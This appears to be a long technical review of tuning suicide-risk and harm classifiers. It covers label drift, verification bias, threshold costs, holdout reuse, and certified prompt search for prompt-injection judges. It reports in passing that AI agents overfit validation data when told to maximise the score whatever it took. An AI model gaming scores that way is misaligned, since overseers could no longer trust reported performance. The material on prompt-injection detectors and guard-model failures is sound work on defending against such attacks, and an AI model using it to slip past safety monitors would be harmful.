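A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch into four levels. The lowest covers mentions of suicide without personal risk, and the highest covers attempts and imminent danger. The researchers converted the scores from OpenAI's moderation model into the same four levels, using thresholds set by hand. The model separated the upper two levels from the lower two with an F1 of 0.860, but its average F1 over the four levels was only 0.395, compared with 0.238 for guessing. It put 69 of the 123 posts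 from the second-highest level into the highest, along with 21 of the 54 posts about passive suicidal thoughts. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a prompt the psychiatrist wrote, had an average F1 of 0.562.

The F1 of 0.860 is also less impressive than it looks, because 335 of the 516 posts belong to the upper two levels and a classifier that called every post high-risk would score 0.787. GPT-4o was much better than the moderation model at telling the four levels apart, yet it scored only 0.724 on the two-way split. When most examples in a set are severe, tuning for F1 favours a classifier that overrates severity. On a second set, of 405 short statements by clinicians, the moderation model's F1 for high risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated milder statements as severe.

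The comparison favours the prompted models, though, because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the labels and the prompt. Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 posts and never differed from him by more than one level, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels don't measure what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Moderation scores do contain some information about severity. In *FigSIM* (2026), a study of suicide memes, three moderation models flagged a larger share of memes as severity increased.

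*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a deployed crisis banner using descriptions of a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained no examination or test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. In a wider test with other patients, the banner appeared for 4 of 14 case descriptions. Six of the 14 mentioned a method of suicide, and only one of those six triggered the banner. Moving a threshold wouldn't fix this, because the more dangerous cases were less likely to trigger the banner.

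### Standards that change during labelling

Labels can also be inconsistent because people change their minds as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners give good or bad grades to the output of a language model that was extracting names from tweets. Two participants had decided that every extracted item must be a proper noun, but after seeing more results they wanted to accept an output if most of its items were. One of the two also mentioned giving bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

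People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. More time might not make the criteria stable, because the participants were adapting their standards to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs.

The clinicians who labelled CRADLE Bench, which covers suicide risk, also revised their standards. After the first round of 60 posts, they added a category for child abuse. In the third round, they separated active from passive suicidal thoughts and began to mark whether a crisis was past or ongoing. They made these changes openly and before most of the labelling, which is the best way to handle drift in standards.

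Unrecorded drift is harder to deal with. Suppose a labeller treats "I want to disappear" as harmless in the first hundred conversations and as a crisis in the next hundred. A threshold tuned on all two hundred fits neither standard. If the first hundred are the held-out set and the next hundred are live conversations, measured recall may drop even though users write as before. The developer would see a shift gap and attribute it to a change in the conversations, when only the labeller's standard had changed.

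### Crises that nobody labels

Many companies build their labelled sets from conversations that an earlier classifier flagged, because those are the ones people have read. This leads to what medical statisticians call verification bias, the error that arises when a test result influences who gets checked.

Suppose 1,000 crises occur, and experts label only the 700 that an old classifier flagged. A new classifier catches 680 of those, so its measured recall is 680/700, or 97%. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 it catches. If it catches none, its true recall is 68%, and if it catches all of them, 98%. In general, if experts have labelled a share v of all crises and measured recall is r,

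*v × r ≤ true recall ≤ v × r + (1 − v)*

More labels from the same source don't narrow this range. Even with ten times as many conversations, true recall could be anywhere from 68% to 98% if experts still labelled only what the old classifier flagged.

The comparison between the two classifiers is even more misleading. The old classifier has a recall of 100% on these labels, because the set contains only crises that it flagged, but its true recall is 70%. The new classifier could catch 98% of all crises and still score lower than the old one, and tuning it to maximise measured recall would make it miss the same kinds of crises that the old one misses.

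A similar problem affects *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, where an AI model helps human moderators notice suicidal users. Measured against the moderators' decisions, the model's sensitivity was 87.5%. It flagged 12,602 of the chats in which moderators started the risk procedure and missed 1,799. But the moderators could see the model's flags, so they probably noticed a larger share of the crises it flagged than of those it missed. A crisis that both the model and the moderators missed counts as one of the 140,666 correct negatives. Both effects make the sensitivity look better than it is.

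Adding a second detector reduces the bias but does not remove it. In one batch of 10,000 sessions with a mental health chatbot, *Beyond Simulations* used an LLM judge to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the safety classifier had missed. The judge flagged 68 possible cases, and clinicians confirmed 35. The clinicians did not read sessions that neither system had flagged, so the overall count of missed cases is a lower bound. Finding the rest would require reading a random sample of unflagged conversations.

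### What tuning assumes a missed crisis costs

Even with perfect labels, a developer needs a rule for trading missed crises against false alarms. The best rule is simple if scores are calibrated, meaning that of the conversations with a score of 0.10, 10% really are dangerous. Flagging a conversation with score p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever p is above

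*threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)*

If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold should be 0.01.

Few developers write such costs down. They maximise a standard measure, which amounts to choosing a price without discussing it. Youden's index, common in medical research, is

*Youden's index = recall + specificity − 1*

With calibrated scores, the metric is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence. If half the conversations are dangerous, the threshold is 0.5, so a miss counts as much as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the threshold is 0.0015, and a miss counts as much as 666 false alarms.

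F1 sets a different price. It can also be written as

*F1 = 2 × crises caught / (number of flags + number of crises)*

F1 is twice the number of harmful conversations the classifier flags, divided by the сum of all flagged conversations and all harmful ones. If a conversation's score p is the probability that it is harmful, flagging it adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If that F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40 and a miss counts as much as 1.5 false alarms. That weight depends on how accurate the classifier is, not on what happens to the people it misses.

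Most tuning sets contain a far higher proportion of crises than real traffic does. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If scores are calibrated on a set where half the examples are dangerous, and real prevalence is 0.15%, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a real probability of 0.15%, and a score of 0.99 to about 13%. To flag everything with a real probability of at least 1%, the developer would have to set the threshold at 0.87.

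The next table applies this to an invented classifier. The raw scores of dangerous and harmless conversations follow normal curves of equal width, with means three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.983, about the same as MindGuard's. The traffic is 100,000 conversations, 150 of them dangerous, and a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms.

| How the developer picks the threshold | Crises caught | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
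|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on a half-dangerous tuning set | 141 | 7,300 | 8,200 |
| Best Youden's index, on either mix | 140 | 6,700 | 7,700 |
| Best F1 on real traffic | 60 | 57 | 9,000 |
| Lowest expected cost on real traffic | 121 | 1,600 | 4,500 |

A classifier tuned on a set in which half the examples are dangerous keeps its 94% recall on real traffic, but fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Retuning it on realistic traffic makes the results worse if the developer keeps F1 as the target, because the new threshold misses 90 of the 150 crises. Realistic data and accurate labels don't help when the metric gives too little weight to missed crises.

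The best threshold also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were as bad as 999 false alarms, the best threshold would catch 142 crises and raise about 8,600 false alarms. Somebody has to choose that ratio, because no labelled set contains it.

A real classifier can also rank images well but have an unsuitable threshold. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested moderation systems on AI-generated images. For self-harm, OpenAI's system had an AUROC of 0.95, and 93.3% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 14.9% of the harmful images. That threshold could be reasonable for deleting images automatically, but it would be terrible for finding people in crisis.

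### The case against flagging everything

When a miss could lead to a death, developers may want a classifier to be as sensitive as possible. One experiment showed that this can be done by changing the prompt. Five clinicians labelled the risk in 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot, and a single language model then judged the segments using five prompts of increasing sensitivity. The share of dangerous segments it missed fell from 87% to 0%, while false alarms increased. How well the model appeared to perform therefore depended on what the prompt told it to count as danger.

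Zero misses in a sample this small is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The second most sensitive prompt had a recall of 98.9%, which implies about 90 dangerous segments if it missed only one. The model's errors were also mostly on segments the clinicians disagreed about, so some of its "misses" and "false alarms" may have been reasonable readings.

False alarms can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Krishnan and colleagues warn that overreacting can lead to an unjustified psychiatric evaluation or a call to an emergency contact. It can also take away a place where someone felt safe to talk and make them less willing to seek help later. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It* that hotline messages interrupted conversations about their own life and increased their distress. One complaint can't show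 how common this is, but tuning on labelled messages would never reveal this harm, because it happens after a message is flagged.

Reviewers also have limited time. In the peer-support service, moderators confirmed only 46% of the chats that the AI flagged and did not act on 14,735 flags. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that 172 of 650 Sona chatbot users with clinical symptoms triggered at least one risk alert within 30 days.

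Too many flags can reduce the number of crises that people find. Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 of the invented classifier's flags. The lowest-cost threshold produces about 1,750 flags, so they read them all and find 121 crises. The Youden threshold produces about 6,800, and if they read 2,000 of these in no particular order, they find about 41 crises. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would avoid this loss only if the scores rank severity well, and Krishnan and colleagues found that moderation scores rank it poorly.

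Reducing the harm that false alarms cause may work better than making them rarer. The researchers who tested the five prompts propose an "emergency mode", in which a very sensitive detector runs separately from the chatbot and a flag makes the chatbot follow stricter safety rules while continuing to offer support. The harm from a miss also depends on the rest of the system. In *Beyond Simulations*, the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. A company could therefore use a very low threshold for changing how the chatbot responds, a higher one for sending a conversation to a reviewer, and a higher one still for contacting a relative.

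## The view that tuning is safe with statistical controls

Even with good labels and agreement on how serious a missed crisis is, the developer must still choose among many prompts and thresholds. Statisticians who study the reuse of data don't object to this choice, but they think it becomes a problem when a developer checks version after version on the same examples and then reads the final score as if the examples were new. Their methods account for this reuse, so the developer can set a limit in advance on the share of crises that the chosen classifier may miss.

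Textbook statistical guarantees assume that researchers pick their hypotheses before they gather the data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Prompt tuning breaks this assumption, since the wording of the twelfth prompt depends on the mistakes of the first eleven. Testing each prompt on a new batch of labelled crises would solve the problem, but 20 prompts would need 20 batches.

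### What each look at the data gives away

Every score on a held-out set gives the developer some information about the examples in it. If a small change to the prompt's wording raises the number of crises caught from 41 to 42 out of 50, the improvement may not extend to other examples. A developer who keeps every such change gradually fits the prompt to the held-out set, even without reading the examples.

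In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A program picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data.

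Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the developer and the held-out set. For each prompt, the algorithm compares its score on the training examples with its score on the held-out ones. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, such as 0.04, it returns the training score, and the developer learns only that the scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. The algorithm also adds noise to the tolerance, so that no single example can have much effect on the results.

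With random labels, this algorithm gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes helped predict the label, and the algorithm still found a good classifier. But these experiments used much looser settings than the proof requires. By the proof's formula, measuring the recall of 20 prompts to within 5 percentage points at 90% confidence would take about 4 million labelled crises, even with a budget of one. Using a new batch for every prompt would take about 24,000. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that such worst-case guarantees often fail to beat simply splitting the data.

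The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine-learning competitions, restricts the answers more simply. Competitors see a new score only if it beats their previous best by more than a set margin, and the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise they see the old score again. With a margin of 0.02, a prompt that raises recall from 0.84 to 0.85 gets the answer 0.84. Recall can't rise by 0.02 more than 50 times, so most answers reveal very little, however many prompts the developer submits. For k submissions and n examples, the error of the best score is at most of the order of

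*(ln(k) / n)^(1/3)*

On an ordinary leaderboard, like the one on the competition site Kaggle, the error can grow with the square root of k. But each competitor needs a separate Ladder, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five teams tuning separately against one set of crises would need about five times as many labels as one team.

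Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested an even stricter version in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their AI agents learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. If the developer allows at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the improvements can fall in about 14 million patterns, so the search has only about that many possible outcomes, far fewer than the 2^1000 prompts an unrestricted search might reach. At 95% confidence, the margin of error after the seventh improvement is 0.15 with 500 crises and 0.05 with 5,000, compared with 0.83 and 0.26 for the unrestricted search.

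These margins hold only if the program has no direct access to the held-out messages. The usual tuning loop gives the missed messages to a language model, and this reveals far more than a yes or no answer would. A developer who wants the guarantee must take the missed messages from a separate training set.

On all eight of Bertran and colleagues' tasks, which included classifying images and modelling language, the agents did at least as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores, but the agents that saw full scores didn't overfit either. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score whatever it took, sometimes with smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. The classification tasks in the main experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. With that many, restricting the answers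 loses little but is hardly necessary. With 50 crises, overfitting is a much greater danger, but the same formula gives a margin of 0.47, which is too wide to be useful.

### Learn-then-Test

A developer may only need to know that a prompt's miss rate (1 minus recall) is below a limit, without accurately estimating every prompt's recall. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this check into a series of statistical tests.

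The developer first chooses the limit α and an acceptable probability of error δ. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its true miss rate is above α. If the candidate misses k of m labelled crises, the p-value is

*p = probability of k or fewer misses among m crises if the miss rate is α*

A single candidate passes if p is at most δ. With N candidates, each passes only if its p is at most δ / N (the Bonferroni correction). The probability of passing any candidate that breaks the limit is then at most δ. This guarantee covers all the passing candidates at once, so the developer can choose any of them, even by comparing them on the same examples. The winner's curse may still inflate the chosen prompt's score, but it doesn't affect the guarantee.

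Thresholds don't need the correction, because they have a natural order. The developer starts with the lowest threshold, which misses the fewest crises, and raises it until a test fails. The last threshold that passed is safe to use at the full δ, no matter how many were tested before it. Prompts have no such order, so every extra prompt makes the corrected test stricter. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applied this kind of testing to a fixed list of prompts.

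### CPS tests a fixed list of prompts

Jawad and colleagues adapt these methods to LLM judges that screen for attacks. They define the task as

*maximise the share of harmless inputs let through, subject to miss rate ≤ α*

A prompt can't make up for missed attacks by raising fewer false alarms, as it could if the developer tuned for F1.

The simpler method, CPS (certified prompt search), uses a fifth of the labelled examples for training, three fifths for certification and a fifth for the final test. It draws 20 random samples from the training examples and runs the GEPA optimiser on each, which produces 20 prompts. It scores the prompts on the certification set only after all 20 have been produced. It then computes an upper limit on each prompt's miss rate, discards every prompt whose limit is above α, and picks the remaining prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs. If no prompt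 remains, it returns nothing.

The upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the miss rate u that solves

*probability of k or fewer misses among m attacks at miss rate u = δ / N*

The Verily filter missed 7 of about 126 suicide messages, or 5.6%. If those messages were a random sample of real ones, the upper bound on the filter's true miss rate would be about 9% at 90% confidence. The bound would be about 13% if the filter had been chosen from 20 candidates.

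### CRISP writes new prompts as it goes

CPS can only certify prompts that GEPA generated, so CRISP, the second method, uses the test results to guide the search for new ones. In each of 20 rounds, a language model writes up to two new prompts. One revises the best certified prompt to let through more harmless inputs. The other revises the most promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. The model receives a few training-set examples of what the old prompt got right and wrong.

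The new prompts now depend on earlier test results, so the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list no longer works. CRISP uses Guess-and-Check instead, a method from Rogers and colleagues that limits what the search can learn from the certification set:

1. It computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on the training set. If this is above α, it rejects the prompt without touching the certification set.
2. Otherwise, it computes the same bound on the certification set. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it returns the training bound, and the search learns only that the prompt passed the check.
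3. If the training bound is not higher, it returns a rounded version of the miss rate on the certification set plus a safety margin, and records a failure.

Each check uses a stricter confidence level than the last. After i checks, of which f failed, the permitted probability of error is

*β = δ × c(i) × c(f) / ν, where c(j) = 6 / (π² × (j + 1)²)*

and ν counts the possible sequences of answers with that many checks and failures. The values of c(j) add up to 1, so the total probability of error stays within δ however long the search runs.

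The proof relies on the fact that one could in principle list, before looking at the certification set, every prompt that CRISP would produce after every possible sequence of answers. These prompts form a tree, and the certification data only determine which branch the search follows. The guarantee covers all the branches at once, so it covers the one that CRISP takes.

### Results on attacks and data leaks

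Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on two collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. BIPIA hides the instructions in outside text, while Deepset contains direct attacks. Combining the two collections with two judges and three miss-rate limits (10%, 20% and 30%) gave twelve settings, all with δ = 0.10. CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve and CPS in eight. Every certified prompt kept its miss rate within the limit on the test set. Every certified prompt also stayed within a 30% limit on the test sets of two further tasks, which involved leaks of system prompts and of personal data.

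These are the test results on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge:

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs let through |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt | 38% | 93% |
| GEPA | 40% | 95% |
| MIPROv2 | 21% | 88% |
| ProTeGi, another optimiser | 15% | 78% |
| CPS, limit of 10% or 20% | nothing certified | nothing certified |
| CPS, limit of 30% | 17% | 86% |
| CRISP, limit of 10% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, limit of 20% | 14% | 85% |
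| CRISP, limit of 30% | 18% | 89% |

The miss rate was slightly higher after tuning with GEPA than with the untuned prompt. With 294 attacks in the test set, the standard error is almost 3 points, so this increase doesn't show that tuning did damage. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, GEPA cut the miss rate from 60% to 33%. But GEPA maximises average accuracy, so it can raise the miss rate if false alarms fall by enough.

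To check more than once whether a limit holds, Jawad and colleagues re-split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each split. With a limit of 20%, it certified a prompt 49 times, and the test miss rate was within the limit every time. With a limit of 30%, it succeeded all 50 times. CRISP guarantees only a 90% success rate, and the average miss rates of 9% and 15% were about half the limits. It is therefore more cautious than necessary, which means it blocks more harmless inputs. In one setting with a limit of 10%, its prompt missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless inputs.

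The size of the certification set explains much of this caution. Deepset's set had 149 attacks, so a prompt tested as one of 20 candidates could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still pass a 10% limit. BIPIA's set had 903 attacks, so a prompt could miss about 7% and still pass.

### The cost in labelled crises

The same calculation shows how many labelled crises a company would need. If a prompt misses none of them, the minimum is

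*m ≥ ln(δ / N) / ln(1 − α)*

The next table gives the minimum at 90% confidence, and also the numbers needed if the prompt misses one or two.

| Limit on the miss rate | Prompts tested | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 5% | 20 | 104 | 146 | 182 |
| 1% | 1 | 230 | 388 | 531 |
| 1% | 20 | 528 | 740 | 924 |

Testing 20 prompts instead of one takes only 2.3 times as many crises, which supports the claim that developers can reuse labelled data with a reasonable increase in the number of crises. But tightening the limit from 5% to 1% takes five times as many.

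A good prompt can easily fail a test that uses the minimum number of crises. A prompt with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 35% chance of catching all 104. If the test uses 182 crises and allows two misses, the prompt's chance of passing the test for the 5% miss-rate limit rises to 73%.

The crises must also be a random sample of the ones the classifier will face. If 0.15% of conversations involve a crisis, finding 104 crises would require a random sample of about 69,000 conversations, and finding 528 would require about 350,000.

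CRISP needs still more labels. At a limit of 5%, its first check requires at least 65 training crises without a miss. After ten successes, the eleventh check requires 158. Only a fifth of the data is used for training, so 158 training crises would require about 790 in total. A small training set can also end the search early. With Deepset's 58 training attacks and a limit of 10%, CRISP could use the certification set at most four times.

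Developers often have far fewer examples. Wahi follows the basic rule of the reusable holdout by giving his tuning program only the pass rate on the held-out cases. But his largest test suite has 19 held-out cases, and most of his suites have four to eight. Even if all 19 were crises and a prompt caught every one, its true miss rate could be as high as 11% at 90% confidence. With eight cases, it could be as high as 25%.

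A weaker statistical guarantee requires fewer labelled examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares two ways to set the threshold of a safety monitor. Learn-then-Test and similar methods limit the probability that the chosen threshold's miss rate is above a set maximum. Conformal risk control only keeps the miss rate within that maximum on average, over all the labelled sets the developer might have drawn. For a maximum of 5%, it needs 19 labelled crises, and the developer can set the threshold at the lowest score among them. But the developer has only one labelled set, and there is a 38% chance that a threshold chosen this way misses more than 5% of crises.

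### When a certificate gives false comfort

All these guarantees depend on future conversations coming from the same source as the labelled ones. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the users, the attacks or the judge model can invalidate a certificate. Being stricter about sampling error doesn't solve this. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) found that Learn-then-Test can exceed its limit when the data shift, even though its bounds are very cautious when nothing changes. A certificate based on short messages therefore doesn't protect against the loss of accuracy in long conversations.

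If developers know how the new conversations differ, they can give more weight to the labelled examples that resemble them. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this weighting to extend the guarantees, but warns that large weights may require many more labels. If the labelled data includes only a few crises from long conversations, giving them more weight can't make up for the missing examples.

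A classifier can also meet a limit on its overall miss rate while missing every crisis in one group. If 4% of the labelled crises come late in long conversations, a classifier could miss all of them and still meet a limit of 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar weakness in safety checks on the tools that AI agents use. When the researchers calibrated the checks on three sets of tools and tested them on a fourth, an overall limit of 2% held in only 12 of 24 conditions, while separate limits for each field of a tool call held in all 24. A company could likewise certify each range of conversation depths separately, but with 20 prompts and a limit of 5%, each range would need at least 104 crises, or 520 for five ranges.

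Wrong labels are also a problem, because the methods treat them as correct. If an old classifier flagged 70% of crises and experts labelled only those, a new classifier with a certified miss rate of 5% could still miss a third of all crises.

The evidence for CPS and CRISP also comes from tasks quite unlike crisis detection. In the BIPIA and Deepset tests, the judge read a single text (at most 2,000 characters in BIPIA), and about 40% to 50% of the examples were attacks. The strictest limit on missed attacks was 10%, which would allow one in ten crises to go unnoticed. The mathematics would be the same for suicide risk, but nobody has yet shown that a prompt search can find judges that meet a limit of 1% or 5% without flagging a large share of harmless conversations.

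The kind of mistake the limit applies to also matters. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) limited the average error of a system that predicts changes of emotion. The system met the limit partly by making no prediction in most cases. On one dataset, it made predictions in only 2% to 11% of cases. Its average error was 8% to 14% over all dialogues, but 51% to 57% in the dialogues where it made predictions. Similarly, a classifier can meet a limit on false alarms by never flagging anyone, or a limit on misses by flagging everyone. CPS and CRISP look for the certified prompt with the fewest false alarms, but they don't guarantee that the number is acceptable.

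With a tight limit and few labels, the search may certify nothing, as happened to CPS in four of the twelve settings. The company must then collect more labelled examples of crises, accept a higher limit or keep its current classifier. Keeping the current classifier isn't necessarily safer, because the lack of a certified replacement doesn't show that the old one misses fewer people.

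## How to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of new conversations

Suppose a tuned classifier has a recall of 0.90 on its tuning set and 0.76 on live conversations. The 0.14 drop could come from luck in tuning, long conversations, or both. A held-out set splits the drop into a selection gap and a shift gap, but it doesn't show whether tuning widened the shift gap. To find that out, the developer must also test the classifier as it was before tuning.

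### The two-by-two test

The developer keeps a copy of the untuned classifier and scores both versions on two sets of crises. One set contains fresh examples from the same source as the tuning set, and the other long, live conversations. Experts label both sets by the same rules. The table shows four invented outcomes. In each, the tuned version scored 0.90 on its tuning set and 0.76 on live conversations.

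| Explanation | Untuned, old source | Tuned, old source | Untuned, live | Tuned, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tuning score was lucky | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Tuning did damage | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Live conversations are harder | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Tuning helped only on the old source | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

If the score was due to luck, recall drops as soon as the developer uses fresh examples, and tuning makes no difference on either set. If tuning made the classifier worse, the untuned version does better on both sets. If live conversations are harder to classify, both versions have 0.14 lower recall on them, but the tuned version still scores 0.10 higher than the untuned one.

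The last row is a mixture. The tuned prompt has learned something true of the old examples, such as their blunt wording, that doesn't help with live conversations. The tuned version's own figures are the same as in the row above, so a developer who tested only that version couldn't tell the two apart. The right response differs, though. In one case the company should keep the tuned version and improve how it handles long conversations, and in the other it should go back to the untuned one. The number that distinguishes them is

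*benefit lost = (tuned − untuned, old source) − (tuned − untuned, live)*

The difference is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 if live conversations are simply harder, and 0.10 − (−0.04) = 0.14 if tuning helped only on the old source.

The comparison is fair only if both versions flag about the same share of harmless conversations. Otherwise, tuning could raise recall just by making the classifier flag more conversations overall. The live conversations that the experts read also need to be chosen without using either version's flags, because a sample based on one version's flags would favour that version.

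If the two versions disagree on a fifth of the crises, the standard error of the lost benefit is about 0.09 with 50 crises in each set, which is too large to detect a loss of 0.14 reliably. With 200 in each set, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

Wrong labels can distort all four figures, so the test doesn't measure the label gap. It also doesn't show what makes live conversations harder. To isolate the effect of length, a developer could insert the old messages into long conversations, as Kalinich and colleagues did, and score both versions of the classifier on those too.

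### Rebuilt test sets for images and text

Researchers in image recognition faced the same question earlier. For almost ten years they had compared their models on the same images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many suspected the models had become fitted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals and had them labelled in nearly the same way. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

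For a single model, they point out, it is unclear how to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of new images. They therefore compared many models from different years. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they came from more rounds of tuning. Instead, the results followed the line

*new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2*

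Each one-point gain on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. So the progress was real, although the old scores overstated how well the models did on the new images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would look the same if tuning had inflated every model's old score by about the same amount.

Recht and colleagues built three test sets by choosing differently from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, and average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. They tried to match the difficulty of the main set to the original by using the share of labellers who agreed that a photograph showed the named object, but they estimated that share from about ten people per photograph. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias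 in Dataset Replication* that this made the new set harder than intended. The new photographs came from a pool of lower average quality, so a high rating was more likely to be too high by chance. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

A study of text is closer to harm detection. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 models that answer questions about a passage. On a new test set drawn from Wikipedia, like the original, the models' scores differed from their old ones by only 1.5 points on average. (The score is a form of F1 that measures word overlap between two answers.) The researchers then used the same procedure to build test sets from other sources, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

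| Source of the new passages | Average loss, models | Average loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

In the terms used for harm classifiers, the selection gap was close to zero and the shift gap was large. People's scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the new passages weren't much harder in themselves. A company could run the same check by having clinicians who didn't write the labels judge both sets of conversations.

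### Kaggle's results and small tuning sets

Kaggle competitions provide evidence from many more tasks. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set while they work, and a private part decides the final ranking. When the split is random, as it usually is, a difference between the two scores can't come from new kinds of data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below about 1 percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

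These findings are poor evidence that tuning on a few dozen crises is safe, because most of the competitions had far larger test sets, which alone could explain much of the reassuring result. Luck raised the best score of the 20 invented prompts by about 11 points with 50 crises, but would raise it by less than 1 point with 10,000. The most popular accuracy competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. Even if luck had affected each submission's score independently, it would have raised the best score by only about 0.4 points.

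Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they set aside five with unusually large differences. Three of these had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, one had data from only seven people, and one had a split that wasn't random. The differences shrank among the best submissions in these competitions, so they may reflect noise and poor splits more than tuning. But a typical set of labelled crises is much more like these five than the other 29. Restricting the scores that competitors see may not help enough either. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in Blum and Hardt's Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

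The stable rankings don't carry over well to prompts either. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared prompts' scores on small slices of validation data with their scores on test examples. Across 34 combinations of model and task, the median correlation was 0.20, and the chosen prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. The correlation was low partly because the test scores came from at most 80 examples and were noisy. Most of the prompts were also the search's best candidates, which are harder to rank than image models of very different quality.

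Prompt tuning still often produces real gains. In the 17 runs by Mitra and Mahmud that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Hu and Tang found overstatements of 13 to 20 points with 16 examples, which are as large as the losses on Reddit and Amazon passages. The older studies suggest that new data matter more than tuning when test sets are large, but with a few dozen crises, either could have the larger effect.

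### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

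These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that rarely flags anything does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls when fewer of the prompts are harmless. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, lost 26.2 points, but it would have lost about 24 even if its error rates had been the same on both sets.

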